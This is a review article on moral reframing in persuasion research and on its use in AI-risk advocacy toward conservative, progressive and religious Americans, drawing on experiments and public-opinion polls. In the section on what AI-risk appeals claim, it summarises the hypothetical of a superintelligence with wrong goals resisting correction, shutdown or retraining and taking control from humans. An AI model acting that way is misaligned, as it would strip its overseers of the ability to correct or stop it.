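# Moral reframing of AI risk for conservative, progressive and religious audiences

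## What is moral reframing, and why is it used for AI risk?

Moral reframing is a persuasion technique in which a speaker argues for a position by appealing to moral values that the listener already holds but that people do not usually associate with that position. The speaker may be motivated by different values. For example, supporters of same-sex marriage in the United States usually argue that gay Americans deserve equal rights. To persuade conservatives, a supporter might argue instead that gay Americans are proud and patriotic citizens. Some people who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe now use moral reframing to address conservatives, progressives and religious believers.

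The example comes from *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019), a review by two of the psychologists who did much of the research. The review opens with advice from Blaise Pascal, who wrote in the seventeenth century that to persuade someone, you should learn which principles they accept and then look for a connection between those principles and the matter at hand. Framing means choosing the central idea that gives an issue its meaning. Moral framing bases that idea on a moral concern, and moral reframing picks the concern to suit an audience that would normally reject the position. The technique works in either political direction. For example, a supporter of military spending can tell liberals that the armed forces help poor and minority recruits overcome disadvantage.

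Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, give much the same definition, and in both works the listener starts out opposed to the position. This fits AI risk only loosely, because many listeners have no settled view of it. Feinberg and Willer also include studies on issues that belong to neither political camp, such as vaccine hesitancy and stem cell technology, and AI risk is probably closer to these than to abortion or gun control. The definition at the start of this section therefore requires only that the values be the listener's and that they not usually be linked with the position.

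### Moral foundations theory

To reframe an argument, a speaker needs some idea of what the audience values. Most researchers in this field take theirs from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed in the 2000s. According to the theory, moral judgement draws on several basic concerns, or foundations, to which people give different weight. The original version has five:

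- Care, the concern to prevent suffering: it is wrong to kick a dog for fun.
- Fairness, the concern for equal treatment: it is wrong to pay two people differently for the same work.
- Loyalty, the concern for one's own group: it is wrong to sell your country's secrets.
- Authority, the concern for tradition and rank: it is wrong for a pupil to insult a teacher.
- Purity, which some authors call sanctity, the concern to keep body and sacred things from defilement: it is wrong to desecrate a grave, even if nobody ever finds out.

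Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which hold groups together.

The political claim rests on *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009). In four studies, American liberals consistently endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally. Conservatives in these studies also cared about suffering, but they gave other concerns similar weight. An argument based on care should therefore have some appeal for almost everyone, while one based on purity may have little appeal for many liberals.

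Critics dispute both the measurement and the theory. *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) introduced the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the instrument behind most of the evidence. A later study of its Dutch translation, *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, sorts the complaints into three groups. First, questions meant to measure the same foundation often correlate weakly with one another. In the Dutch data, every foundation scored below 0.53 on the usual index of this consistency, where researchers conventionally look for about 0.7. Second, a five-factor model fits people's answers poorly. Third, different populations answer in different patterns, so comparing their scores may mean little. This third problem matters for anyone choosing an appeal by party. *Remapping the foundations of morality* cites a meta-analysis in which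 the correlations between foundations and political orientation were close to zero in Black samples.

Defenders of the theory have changed it in response. Atari and colleagues (2023) built a new questionnaire with six foundations, splitting fairness into equality (everyone gets the same treatment) and proportionality (people get what they have earned). *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* describes proportionality as a value that liberals and conservatives share, while equality is more a value of the left. Advocates who appeal to "fairness" would benefit from knowing which of the two their audience will take it to mean.

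A deeper objection is that there may be only one foundation, perceived harm. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, describe a man who "intentionally gished the little girl, who cried". "Gish" is not a word, yet readers condemn the man at once. Schein and Gray infer that people judge acts using a template in which an agent intentionally harms someone vulnerable. The harm only has to be perceived, and perceptions differ between cultures and political parties. On this account, conservatives moralize chastity and patriotism because they see real harm when people abandon them. The five foundations would then be categories of moral values, like genres of music, rather than separate mechanisms in the mind. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, extend the argument across cultures.

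Purity is the hardest test of the idea that all morality is about harm, since desecrating a grave seems to hurt no one. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* reviews three decades of published definitions and concludes that researchers have used the word for various concerns, all of which rest on perceived harm. But in the three studies of *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, participants judged defiling oneself to be worse than harming oneself, though they judged defiling and harming other people equally wrong. The first result would be hard to explain if purity were only a kind of harm. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* takes a middle view that seems about right. It holds that the evidence for exactly five or six foundations is mixed, but that people do distinguish between kinds of moral norm, such as harm, fairness and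 loyalty.

Moral reframing can work whether or not Schein and Gray are right, because it requires only that audiences respond to different moral language. If they are right, though, the explanation changes: a patriotic argument persuades a conservative by helping them see a victim. An advocate should then worry less about matching moral foundations than about showing what the harm is and who or what causes it. That could be difficult with AI, because the harm lies in the future and the listener may not know whether to blame the machine or the company that built it.

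### What AI risk appeals claim

An AI risk appeal is a public argument that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that something should be done about it. Most such appeals use the same basic argument, which starts with the possibility that AI companies will build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Engineers train modern AI systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure what goals a system has learned. Advocates say that alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, has not solved this problem. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction, because people could stop it from pursuing those goals by switching it off or retraining it. If it were capable enough, humans could permanently lose control, and in the worst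 case everyone would die.

Critics dispute each step. Some doubt that superintelligence is near, or even possible. Others expect engineers to solve the control problem as they go, or think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already causes. Advocates also disagree about the remedy. Some want an international ban on superintelligence until scientists can show how to control it, some want a pause or a slower pace, and others want compulsory safety tests, legal liability for developers or public money for alignment research. People who warn about AI risk may therefore be asking for quite different policies, and a listener can accept the danger without supporting any of them.

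### Why advocates reach for the technique

Many of the people who make these arguments come from a narrow part of the political and religious spectrum. The most cited figure comes from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research. In 2024 it surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI risk as one of its causes. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that four of the researchers and two of the effective altruists called themselves conservative. *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024), also from AE Studio, summarizes this as more than 98% not identifying as conservative. About 55% of the researchers and 80% of the effective altruists were progressive to some degree, and the remaining non-conservatives held a range of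 other views.

AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through posts on two internet forums, so the respondents selected themselves, and the effective altruists in the sample did not work on technical alignment. *EA Survey 2024* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025), a larger survey of the same movement, shows a similar but less extreme pattern: 70% of 2,078 respondents leaned left, 4.5% leaned right and 7.3% were libertarian. The latest figure on religion comes from *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss), in which about 80% of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. Nobody knows how well these samples represent effective altruists, and none of them represents AI risk advocates as a whole, who also include campaigners, politicians and clergy with no tie to the movement.

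AE Studio also asked about moral values, using a version of the questionnaire with three factors: traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Both groups scored high on compassion and low on traditionalism, which covers respect for authority, loyalty and the customs of a community. Their views on liberty varied widely. People with this profile will tend to find arguments about suffering and lost lives compelling, and will not readily think of arguments based on custom or reverence.

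People trying to reduce AI risk want laws and treaties, which require votes from people unlike themselves. In the United States, the next election can undo a policy that only one party supports, and most adults identify with a religion. AE Studio gave a more urgent reason in 2024. It argued that anyone who cared about alignment had to be able to talk to Republicans, because they were about to control the federal government during what the company expected to be a critical period for AI.

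People seldom make morally reframed arguments on their own. In experiments, Feinberg and Willer asked liberals and conservatives to write something that would persuade the other side, with a cash prize for success. Fewer than 10% appealed to the other side's values. But when given a choice of two texts, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives correctly picked the reframed one as more persuasive to their opponents. People may therefore fail to reframe their arguments more from lack of practice than from lack of understanding.

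Scruples also keep some people from reframing their messages. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals to choose a message for an imagined group of conservatives who cared little about the environment. Most of them (73%) chose the message in conservative language because they expected it to work. Those who refused wanted to stay true to their own beliefs. But participants generally associated the liberal message with more integrity, whichever one they had chosen. AI risk advocates may well feel the same mixture of confidence and unease when they speak to conservative or religious groups they don't belong to, though no one in the study had to address a real audience.

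### One claim in four vocabularies

The four arguments below, invented for illustration, all support the claim that "no one should build superintelligence before it can be controlled".

- Care: "An uncontrolled superintelligence could kill billions of people who have no way to protect themselves. Nobody should build one until we know how to keep them safe."
- Fairness: "A few companies would take the profits while everyone else shared the danger, without ever having agreed to it. Until someone can control such a machine, nobody has the right to impose it on the rest of us."
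- Loyalty: "We owe our country to those who defended it, and we owe it to our children. A machine that no one controls would answer to no nation, so we must neither build one nor let anyone else build one."
- Purity, or reverence: "Human life is sacred and is not ours to gamble with. To make a power greater than ourselves, before we can govern it, is to treat a holy thing as raw material."

For most audiences the first argument is ordinary advocacy, because people already link care with AI risk. The last two are clearer cases of moral reframing when a secular progressive addresses them to conservatives or believers. All four arguments concern the same danger, a superintelligence beyond human control, and support the same restraint, but they rely on different facts. The fairness argument holds only if the profits would go to a few people, and the loyalty argument only if the machine would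 serve no country. Any change of moral vocabulary involves choosing which true consequences of a danger to emphasize.

Suppose the patriotic speaker instead says that China will build a superintelligence and use it to dominate the United States. This still appeals to loyalty, but it makes a different factual claim, that the danger is a machine working as intended for a hostile government. A listener could firmly believe this and still think loss of control is a fantasy.

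Reframing can also change the policy a speaker recommends. A speaker who cites the Chinese threat may conclude that America must build superintelligence before China does, which contradicts the original claim unless someone learns to control superintelligence before it is built. AE Studio's case for conservatives holds that alignment does not require slowing progress, so a senator who accepts it has not been persuaded to support a pause. Yet more than 60% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's own survey favoured pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically.

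Finally, an advocate can keep the wording and change the messenger. The reverent argument may sound different to a congregation when it comes from their pastor rather than a software engineer, because they see the pastor as an in-group messenger, or one of their own. In practice, the words and the speaker are hard to separate. Feinberg and Willer cite a study in which patriotic appeals for the environment moved conservatives largely because readers assumed the author was conservative. An experimenter who changes only the vocabulary may therefore also change who readers think is speaking.

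## Does moral reframing change minds on other issues?

Psychologists have tested moral reframing mostly on American political issues. In nearly every study, they write several arguments for one position, each based on a different moral concern, and give each participant one of them at random. Everyone then answers the same questions about the position. If conservatives who read a patriotic argument end up more favourable to the position than conservatives who read an egalitarian one, the texts probably caused the difference, since chance decided who read which. The early experiments found sizeable shifts, but several later ones found small shifts or none.

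### The founding experiments

Environmental campaigners usually argue from care, by describing the damage that pollution and climate change do. In 2013 Feinberg and Willer tested whether conservatives would respond better to an argument from purity. One group of participants read an opinion piece about the devastation and danger that a failing environment brings. Another read one about how dirty and disgusting pollution is and how it contaminates the body. A third read a history of neckties. According to the procedure quoted in *Replication of The moral roots of environmental attitudes by Feinberg and Willer*, participants then rated how strongly they felt five emotions, including disgust, and finally answered questions about environmental attitudes, environmental laws and global warming.

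Conservatives who had read about contamination expressed more concern for the environment, more support for environmental laws and more belief in climate change than conservatives who had read about devastation. The disgust they reported partly explained the difference. But nobody in the experiment read a plain factual account of pollution, so the result doesn't show whether purity language works better than information alone.

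Two years later the same psychologists published four persuasion experiments on other issues, two aimed at conservatives and two at liberals. Participants read an article of about 260 to 350 words and then rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. The table's last column shows how much agreement differed between the two texts among the people the reframed one was meant to persuade. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the set of true effects that would fit the data.

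| Issue and number of participants | Reframed argument | Comparison text | Target audience | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act, or "Obamacare" (258) | Purity: uninsured people mean more infection and disease | Fairness: health coverage is a basic right | Conservatives | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
| Military spending (306) | Fairness: the military helps disadvantaged people gain equal standing | Loyalty and authority: the military unites the nation and keeps it the greatest in the world | Liberals | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
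| Same-sex marriage (261) | Loyalty: same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans | Fairness: all citizens deserve equal treatment | Conservatives | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |
| Same-sex marriage (same experiment) | Loyalty, as above | A history of skiing | Conservatives | 0.52 (0.02 to 1.02) |
| English as the official language (278) | Fairness: immigrants who learn English face less discrimination and find better jobs | A history of wearing ties | Liberals | 0.42 (0.07 to 0.77) |

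All of these differences favour the reframed text, but several intervals come close to zero. On the broader question of universal health care, the health care text raised conservatives' support by only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

The marriage experiment is the most informative of the four because it included both a conventional argument, based on fairness, and a neutral text about skiing. Conservatives who read the fairness argument held much the same views as those who read about skiing, while those who read the loyalty argument were more favourable than either group. Without the neutral text, the experiment could not have shown whether the loyalty argument persuaded conservatives or the fairness argument simply annoyed them.

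"Conservative" in these results means only mildly conservative. The researchers estimated each effect for someone one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) to the right or left of the average participant, who leaned left. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), with a midpoint of 4, the "conservative" was at about 4.7 in the health care experiment and about 4.9 in the marriage experiment. The "liberals" in the other two experiments were near 2. The findings about conservatives therefore apply best to people slightly right of centre.

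### Why it might work

Feinberg and Willer explain the effect as a perceived match between the argument and the listener's moral convictions. Suppose a liberal who thinks of the military as a tool of national power reads that it lifts poor recruits out of poverty. If she cares about inequality, she now has a reason to support military funding that she will find hard to dismiss, because it rests on something she already believes.

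The researchers tested this explanation with mediation analysis, a statistical method for checking whether an effect passes through an intermediate step. In the military experiment, the proposed step was the belief that the military promotes fairness. The analysis first estimates how much the reframed text strengthens that belief, then how closely the belief predicts support for military spending after controlling for which text people read. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the effect that may have passed through the belief.

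Liberals who read the fairness text rated the military 0.63 points higher as a promoter of fairness than liberals who read the patriotic text, and the estimated indirect effect was distinguishable from zero. The argument's novelty looked like it might also explain the effect, but when the researchers analyzed novelty and fairness together, only fairness still mattered. In the marriage experiment, conservatives said that the loyalty text resonated more with their values than the fairness text did, which helped explain their greater support.

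The experiment on official English tested the explanation more directly. Before reading anything, participants filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, so the researchers knew how much each person valued fairness instead of guessing it from their politics. The fairness argument raised support by 0.48 points among people who valued fairness highly relative to the other foundations, but had no detectable effect among those who gave it little weight.

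Mediation analysis has a well-known weakness because researchers can randomly assign the texts but not the belief thought to mediate their effect. A reader who comes to support military spending for some other reason may afterwards decide that the military is fair. Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023), in *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates*, found a similar pattern in support for politicians and acknowledge that the evidence for it is only correlational.

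Other explanations fit some of the same data. Feinberg and Willer cite work by Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty (2013), in which conservatives responded to reframed environmental messages partly because they found the messages clear and relatable. Readers' assumptions about who wrote a message may also matter, as they did for the patriotic environmental appeals that Wolsko and colleagues tested.

Listeners' values are not the only thing that affects which arguments persuade them. Conservatives value care about as much as the binding foundations, yet an argument about environmental harm moved them less than one about contamination. Perhaps they had already heard the argument from harm and rejected it, or perhaps they associate it with liberals.

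### Tests on political candidates

Presidential candidates are a harder test, because most people have firm views of them when an election is close. About ten weeks before the 2016 election, Völkel and Feinberg (2016), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, showed 397 Americans a short attack on Donald Trump. One version accused him of disloyalty, for example by dodging the draft during the Vietnam War, and the other accused him of unfairness for discriminating against Muslims. Participants then rated their likelihood of voting for him from 0 to 100. Conservatives averaged 56 after the loyalty attack and 75 after the fairness attack.

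A second experiment, with 392 participants, tested the same approach on liberals' support for Hillary Clinton. Liberals who read that she had accepted millions of dollars from Wall Street banks rated their likelihood of voting for her at 63, compared with 76 for liberals who read that she had failed American soldiers and put her own goals before the nation. The first group also felt colder towards her, but found it no harder to accept her as president.

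These differences are large, but the groups were small. Only 85 conservatives took part in the Trump experiment, and the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere between 6 and 32 points. Völkel and Feinberg acknowledge that they had no control group, so nobody can tell which of the two attacks changed people's minds. The attacks also made different accusations. A conservative may think draft-dodging is a worse fault in a president than a proposed limit on Muslim immigration, whatever moral language the accuser uses.

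Voelkel and colleagues avoided most of these problems. In two experiments, 4,138 Americans read about Scott Miller, an invented Democrat running for president in 2020 on a programme of new jobs, a higher minimum wage, wider health coverage and paid parental leave. He defended these policies in terms of economic justice, fairness and compassion in one version of his speech, and in terms of patriotism, family, hard work and respect for tradition in another. For the second experiment, the researchers used a nationally representative sample and recorded their hypotheses and methods in advance (preregistration).

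On a scale from 0 to 100, the traditional speech raised support among conservatives by 13 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second, compared with the speech about justice. "Conservative" meant moderately conservative, well to the right of the estimated conservatives of 2015. The traditional speech also raised support among moderates, by 5 and 4 points, which the researchers had not expected. Across all participants, the gains were also 5 and 4 points. Giving Miller a more ambitious set of policies raised his support by 4 points in the first experiment and had no reliable effect in the second.

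When Voelkel and colleagues reduced the answers to yes or no, which is closer to a real vote, the traditional speech still won more support overall. They could not consistently show that the gain came from conservatives, perhaps because yes-or-no answers carry less information.

Participants knew that Miller was a Democrat, so a speaker does not have to hide which side he is on. Feinberg and Willer doubt, though, that the technique would work for a speaker the audience despises. They suggest that liberals would reject a fairness argument for military spending if Trump made it. Voelkel and colleagues also raise the possibility that conservatives liked Miller because he sounded like a less loyal Democrat. If so, the speech worked by changing their view of him, and the same words might do less for a policy with no candidate attached.

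### Evidence from outside the online experiment

A few studies have used something other than an online article followed by a questionnaire, or measured something that demands more of people than giving an opinion. Feinberg and Willer describe a field experiment by Kalla, Levine and Broockman in which canvassers went door to door to talk about abortion. Early in each conversation, the canvasser drew out a moral value the resident held. Pro-choice appeals were persuasive when the canvasser then put them in terms of that value. This method follows Pascal's advice more closely than most experiments do, because the canvasser asks what the resident believes instead of inferring it from her party.

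Bloemraad and colleagues (2016) surveyed a representative sample of registered voters in California about giving legal status to undocumented immigrants. Of the arguments they tried, only the one about keeping families together persuaded conservatives. In a study by Feygina and colleagues (2010), people inclined to defend the existing social order were more likely to sign an environmental petition after reading that protecting nature was part of the American way of life.

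Giving money is a stricter measure, and the results are similar. Völkel and Feinberg report that patriotic framing affected how much participants in a study by Wolsko and colleagues donated to an environmental fund. In an experiment on charity advertising by Lee and colleagues (2018), liberals were more willing to give when the advertisement appealed to fairness as equality, and conservatives when it appealed to fairness as proportionality.

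### Where the technique has failed

In two experiments with 569 and 558 Americans, psychologists applied all five foundations to immigration, the environment, the economy, social programmes and education. The framed group read ten one-sentence statements, such as "Economic freedom is a cornerstone of what it means to be American". They wrote two or three points supporting each, then answered questions about the issues. The control group answered the questions first.

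Moral reframing failed in the first experiment, which used conservative positions. Liberals who read these positions in the language of care or fairness did not become more conservative. Conservatives, who already agreed with the positions, became more conservative after reading statements about authority or purity.

The second experiment used liberal positions and gave a more favourable result. Conservatives became more liberal, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, after reading statements framed in terms of loyalty, authority or purity, while statements about care and fairness had no effect on them. But liberals shifted about as far as conservatives did in response to the loyalty, authority and purity statements, which is odd if the effect depends on matching the reader's own values. Writing arguments for a position may itself be persuasive, and this design could not separate that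 effect from the effect of the frame.

Moral reframing first succeeded on environmental issues, but some later attempts on the same subject failed. In one large preregistered experiment, psychologists wrote three environmental messages, each using the language of one binding foundation, and compared them with an ordinary environmental message. The binding messages did not narrow the gap between more liberal and more conservative participants in interest in environmental action or intention to take it.

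*Green and Good?* (2024), another preregistered experiment, tested five moral frames for climate messages on 715 American adults. It compared each message with the moral foundations the reader personally endorsed, which should be more accurate than comparing it with the reader's politics. A match made readers no more likely to support climate policies or to think the message effective, but a mismatch made them think it less effective.

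Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Red, blue, and morally alike*, offer a reason for such mixed results. In three experiments with 3,455 participants, they compared finding out a person's most important moral value with assuming it from their ideology. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Climate messages tailored to each person's actual top value modestly increased concern, policy support and similar outcomes across the political spectrum. Messages based on a value wrongly assumed to be a person's highest backfired among moderates and conservatives.

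So an advocate who appeals to purity because her audience votes Republican may be less persuasive than if she had kept to care. This is in some tension with the 2013 experiment, in which purity moved conservatives more than harm did. It also suggests another reading of the early results. Most of those experiments compared a matched message with a mismatched one, and the gap could arise because the mismatch made a message less persuasive. The experiments on same-sex marriage and on Scott Miller are evidence against that reading, because in both the conventional argument did no worse among conservatives than the control text.

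### Compared with plain information

Someone deciding what to write needs to know whether moral language adds anything to a clear statement of the case. Comparing a moral message with an unrelated text, such as a history of skiing, doesn't test this. Few experiments do, and the two best comparisons have conflicting results.

In the first Scott Miller experiment, a control group read the candidate's policies without any statement of his values. Among conservatives, the traditional speech scored 13 points higher than this list of policies, while the speech about justice and fairness did no better than the list. But in the preregistered environmental experiment, binding language did no better than an ordinary environmental message.

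Both results could be right. Voters want to know what kind of person a candidate is, and a speech about tradition gives them information about that which a list of policies lacks. People reading a message about pollution don't need that information, so adding a few words about loyalty or purity may change very little. If so, moral language should help most when listeners are judging the speaker as well as the proposal.

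### Were the failures badly written?

Feinberg and Willer acknowledge that the evidence is inconsistent, and cite experiments by Peterson and Simonovits (2017) and by van de Rijt and colleagues (2016) as examples. They suggest that some of the messages were poorly made. A message might stress the moral concern too little, give no convincing reason to think that the policy serves it, or bury the moral argument under other arguments.

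This reply is plausible, since a single sentence calling economic freedom American is a thin argument compared with a page on how the military helps recruits escape poverty. But anyone who judges a message only by whether it worked can explain away every failure. To make the reply testable, researchers would have to decide what counts as a good message before seeing whether it changes minds.

One way to tell whether the message or the technique failed is to show the message to a separate sample of the target audience and ask whether it makes the position seem to agree with their values. If they say no, the message was bad, and we can learn little about the technique from its failure. If they say yes and the message still persuades nobody, that is evidence against the proposed mechanism.

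The frames in the two experiments on five issues were probably strong enough to notice. Readers in pilot tests generally recognized the intended moral foundation in the statements, and participants used more of the corresponding moral words in their own arguments. But these results don't show that anyone found the link between the policy and the value convincing, so the frames may still have failed for that reason. In the first experiment, participants who used more of the relevant moral language had attitudes similar to those who used less. In the second, the correlations between moral language and attitudes were weak and inconsistent. Moral vocabulary alone therefore seems to have little effect on attitudes.

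Voelkel and colleagues also recommend testing many versions of a binding message in different elections. That would show how much of the effect comes from the technique and how much from one well-written speech. It would also answer the more practical question of how well a typical message works, since campaigners cannot know in advance whether theirs will be among the good ones.

### Losing one's own side

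A message in the other side's language may also reach the speaker's existing supporters. In the experiment on same-sex marriage, liberals who read the patriotic argument were 0.44 points less supportive than liberals who read the equality argument. Neither group differed reliably from liberals who read about skiing, so the patriotic argument probably did not turn liberals against same-sex marriage and may only have failed to strengthen their support.

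The Scott Miller experiments show a similar pattern. Liberals as a whole supported Miller 3 or 4 points less after the traditional speech than after the speech about justice, a difference small enough to be chance. The difference was clearer among extreme liberals and strong Democrats, but even they supported him no less after the traditional speech than after the bare list of policies. Voelkel and colleagues infer that the traditional speech might hurt a Democrat in a primary and help in the general election.

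The average loss is smaller than the gain among conservatives and moderates. But the average can understate the harm to a movement, because the committed members it relies on most for money and volunteers are also the most likely to miss the usual language.

Some reframed arguments may also do harm by what they imply. The purity case for health care presented uninsured Americans as unclean and diseased. A reader could come to support the law while thinking less of the people it was meant to help. Feinberg and Willer warn that purity arguments against immigration may offend liberals and harden their opposition. A progressive who uses the language of contamination could provoke the same reaction in her own supporters.

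### How large and how lasting is the effect?

The effects in the successful experiments are fairly similar in size when converted to a 100-point scale. Half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, for example, is an eighth of the range, or about 13 points. The main differences in the 2015 experiments were 10 to 15 points among the people each message was meant to persuade, and those in the Scott Miller experiments were 10 to 13 points.

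These figures are probably too high for a typical message. Small experiments can reliably detect only large effects, so when researchers mainly publish their successes, published results from small samples tend to overstate the effect. Among the successes, the second Scott Miller experiment deserves the most weight because it was large, preregistered and representative, but it tested only one candidate, to whom nobody had any prior attachment. On climate and the environment, the preregistered experiments suggest modest effects at best.

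Much less is known about how long any change lasts. Nearly all the experiments measured attitudes minutes after participants finished reading. The main exception is Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty, who found that messages based on loyalty, authority and purity made conservatives more likely to recycle, and that the effect persisted over 14 weeks. But recycling is a household habit, and no politician was urging these participants to stop. In a real campaign, opponents would answer a reframed argument, and conservatives might trust a Republican leader's reply more than the original message. Repeating the argument could also strengthen its effect. Voelkel and colleagues mention both possibilities but did not test them.

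It is reasonable, then, to expect moral reframing to gain around 10 points among people who lean against a position, if the message gives them a real reason to connect the position with something they value and they don't already distrust the speaker. In a mixed audience, the gain would be nearer 4 or 5 points. An advocate who guesses her listeners' values from their party and changes only a few words should expect little or no gain, and she may lose some of the people she hoped to persuade.

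## Does moral reframing change minds about AI?

Moral reframing has worked best with people who lean against a position, but most Americans in both parties already worry about AI and want the government to regulate it. An early attempt to use moral reframing to make conservatives more favourable to AI in medicine failed. Later experiments found that moral arguments against particular AI systems persuade people, though no better than practical arguments do, and can make people less willing to compromise.

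### Where the parties stand

In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026). By October the share was 64%, according to an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 8 in 10 adults in that poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed.

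Three other polls used more specific questions. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,002 registered voters. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) covers a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety rules. The oldest poll, from April 2025, is by four political scientists and appears in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025).

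| View | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | about half | about three-quarters | Los Angeles Times |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | 53% | 60% | Eichen and colleagues |
| Nobody should build AI until it is controllable | 83% | 84% | Tech.co |
| Congress should address loss of control | 82% | 87% | Tech.co |
| Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | 77% | 83% | Fox News |
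| The government should strictly regulate AI | 54% | 66% | Eichen and colleagues |
| The US should coordinate with other countries on AI, not act alone | about 4 in 10 | about 6 in 10 | Fox News |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 61% | 74% | Gottfried and colleagues |

The answers depend heavily on the question. Almost all Republicans think AI should be controllable before anyone builds it, but only a small majority want "strict" regulation. Controllability sounds like common sense, while strict regulation may remind people of bureaucracy. Even so, the parties are close on most of these questions. Eichen and colleagues had expected a partisan divide over regulation, since Republicans and Democrats usually disagree about regulating business, but party made no significant difference once they accounted for race, education, gender, income, ideology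 and age.

The partisan gap in concern about AI has also changed. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republican concern then fell by 9 percentage points between 2023 and June 2025, to 50%, while Democratic concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in June 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Democrats are now clearly more worried than Republicans about the pace of AI.

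Confidence in the government to regulate AI has moved in a similar way. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in it. In 2026, under a Republican president, the figures were 61% and 74%. Some of what people tell pollsters about AI regulation is therefore probably a judgement of whoever would do the regulating.

### What polls of churchgoers measure

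Surveys of religious Americans have asked mostly about AI in religious life. Lifeway Research surveyed 1,200 Protestants who attend services at least once a month for *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026). About 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity*. The figure was 67% among those with evangelical beliefs and 55% among the rest. Churchgoers were evenly divided on whether a pastor should use AI to help prepare a sermon, with 44% in favour and 43% against. Barna Group, a Christian research firm, found that most pastors and practising Christians worry about AI replacing God but use it anyway, according to Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*.

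The surveys show that many Protestants feel uneasy about AI for reasons connected with their faith. This unease is different from fear of a catastrophe. A churchgoer who dislikes the idea of a chatbot writing the sermon may have no opinion about superintelligence, or about whether Congress should act on it. An advocate could begin from that unease, but these figures don't show how many believers accept the case for AI risk or would support a particular law.

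### What is left to persuade people of

Psychologists developed moral reframing to persuade people who oppose a position. If 83% of Republicans already agree that nobody should build AI until it is controllable, even a perfect message could raise agreement by only 17 points. Advocates who want to use the technique should look for questions on which their audience still disagrees with them.

About 6 in 10 Republicans in the Fox News poll preferred that the United States act alone rather than coordinate with other countries, which is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty on superintelligence. Republicans in the Associated Press-NORC poll were also more likely than Democrats to call it highly important to compete with countries like China. A Republican could want AI kept under human control and still reject a treaty because he expects China to cheat. An appeal to loyalty might not weaken that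 objection and might even strengthen it. Explaining how inspectors could verify that both countries were complying might work better.

Many people also agree with AI risk advocates without caring very much. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems. AI has since become an issue in American elections, partly because of disputes over data centres, so it may rank higher now. But voters who tell pollsters that AI needs an off switch may never choose a candidate for that reason.

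Most experiments on moral reframing measured whether people agreed with a position. For AI risk, it may matter more whether people who already agree come to see the issue as important, and whether they accept the policies the parties disagree on.

### An attempt to sell medical AI to conservatives

In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) looked for a way to reduce distrust of AI, the opposite of what AI risk advocates want. They worried that this distrust would keep people from benefiting from self-driving cars and automated diagnosis. The paper came out before ChatGPT, when few people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation.

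Their first three studies measured who distrusted AI. In the first, 400 Americans rated how comfortable they would be relying on AI. More socially conservative people were less comfortable with AI that diagnoses diseases, AI that drives cars, and AI in general. The relationship was modest. After the researchers accounted for age, gender, income and education, someone one standard deviation more conservative was 0.13 to 0.19 standard deviations less comfortable.

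Conservatives also saw more risk in the two specific uses. But the link between conservatism and the perceived risk of AI in general was too weak to distinguish from zero, even though all participants had just read a warning that AI could become more intelligent than humans, develop its own goals and hurt people. Castelo and Ward did not ask how likely participants thought such a catastrophe was.

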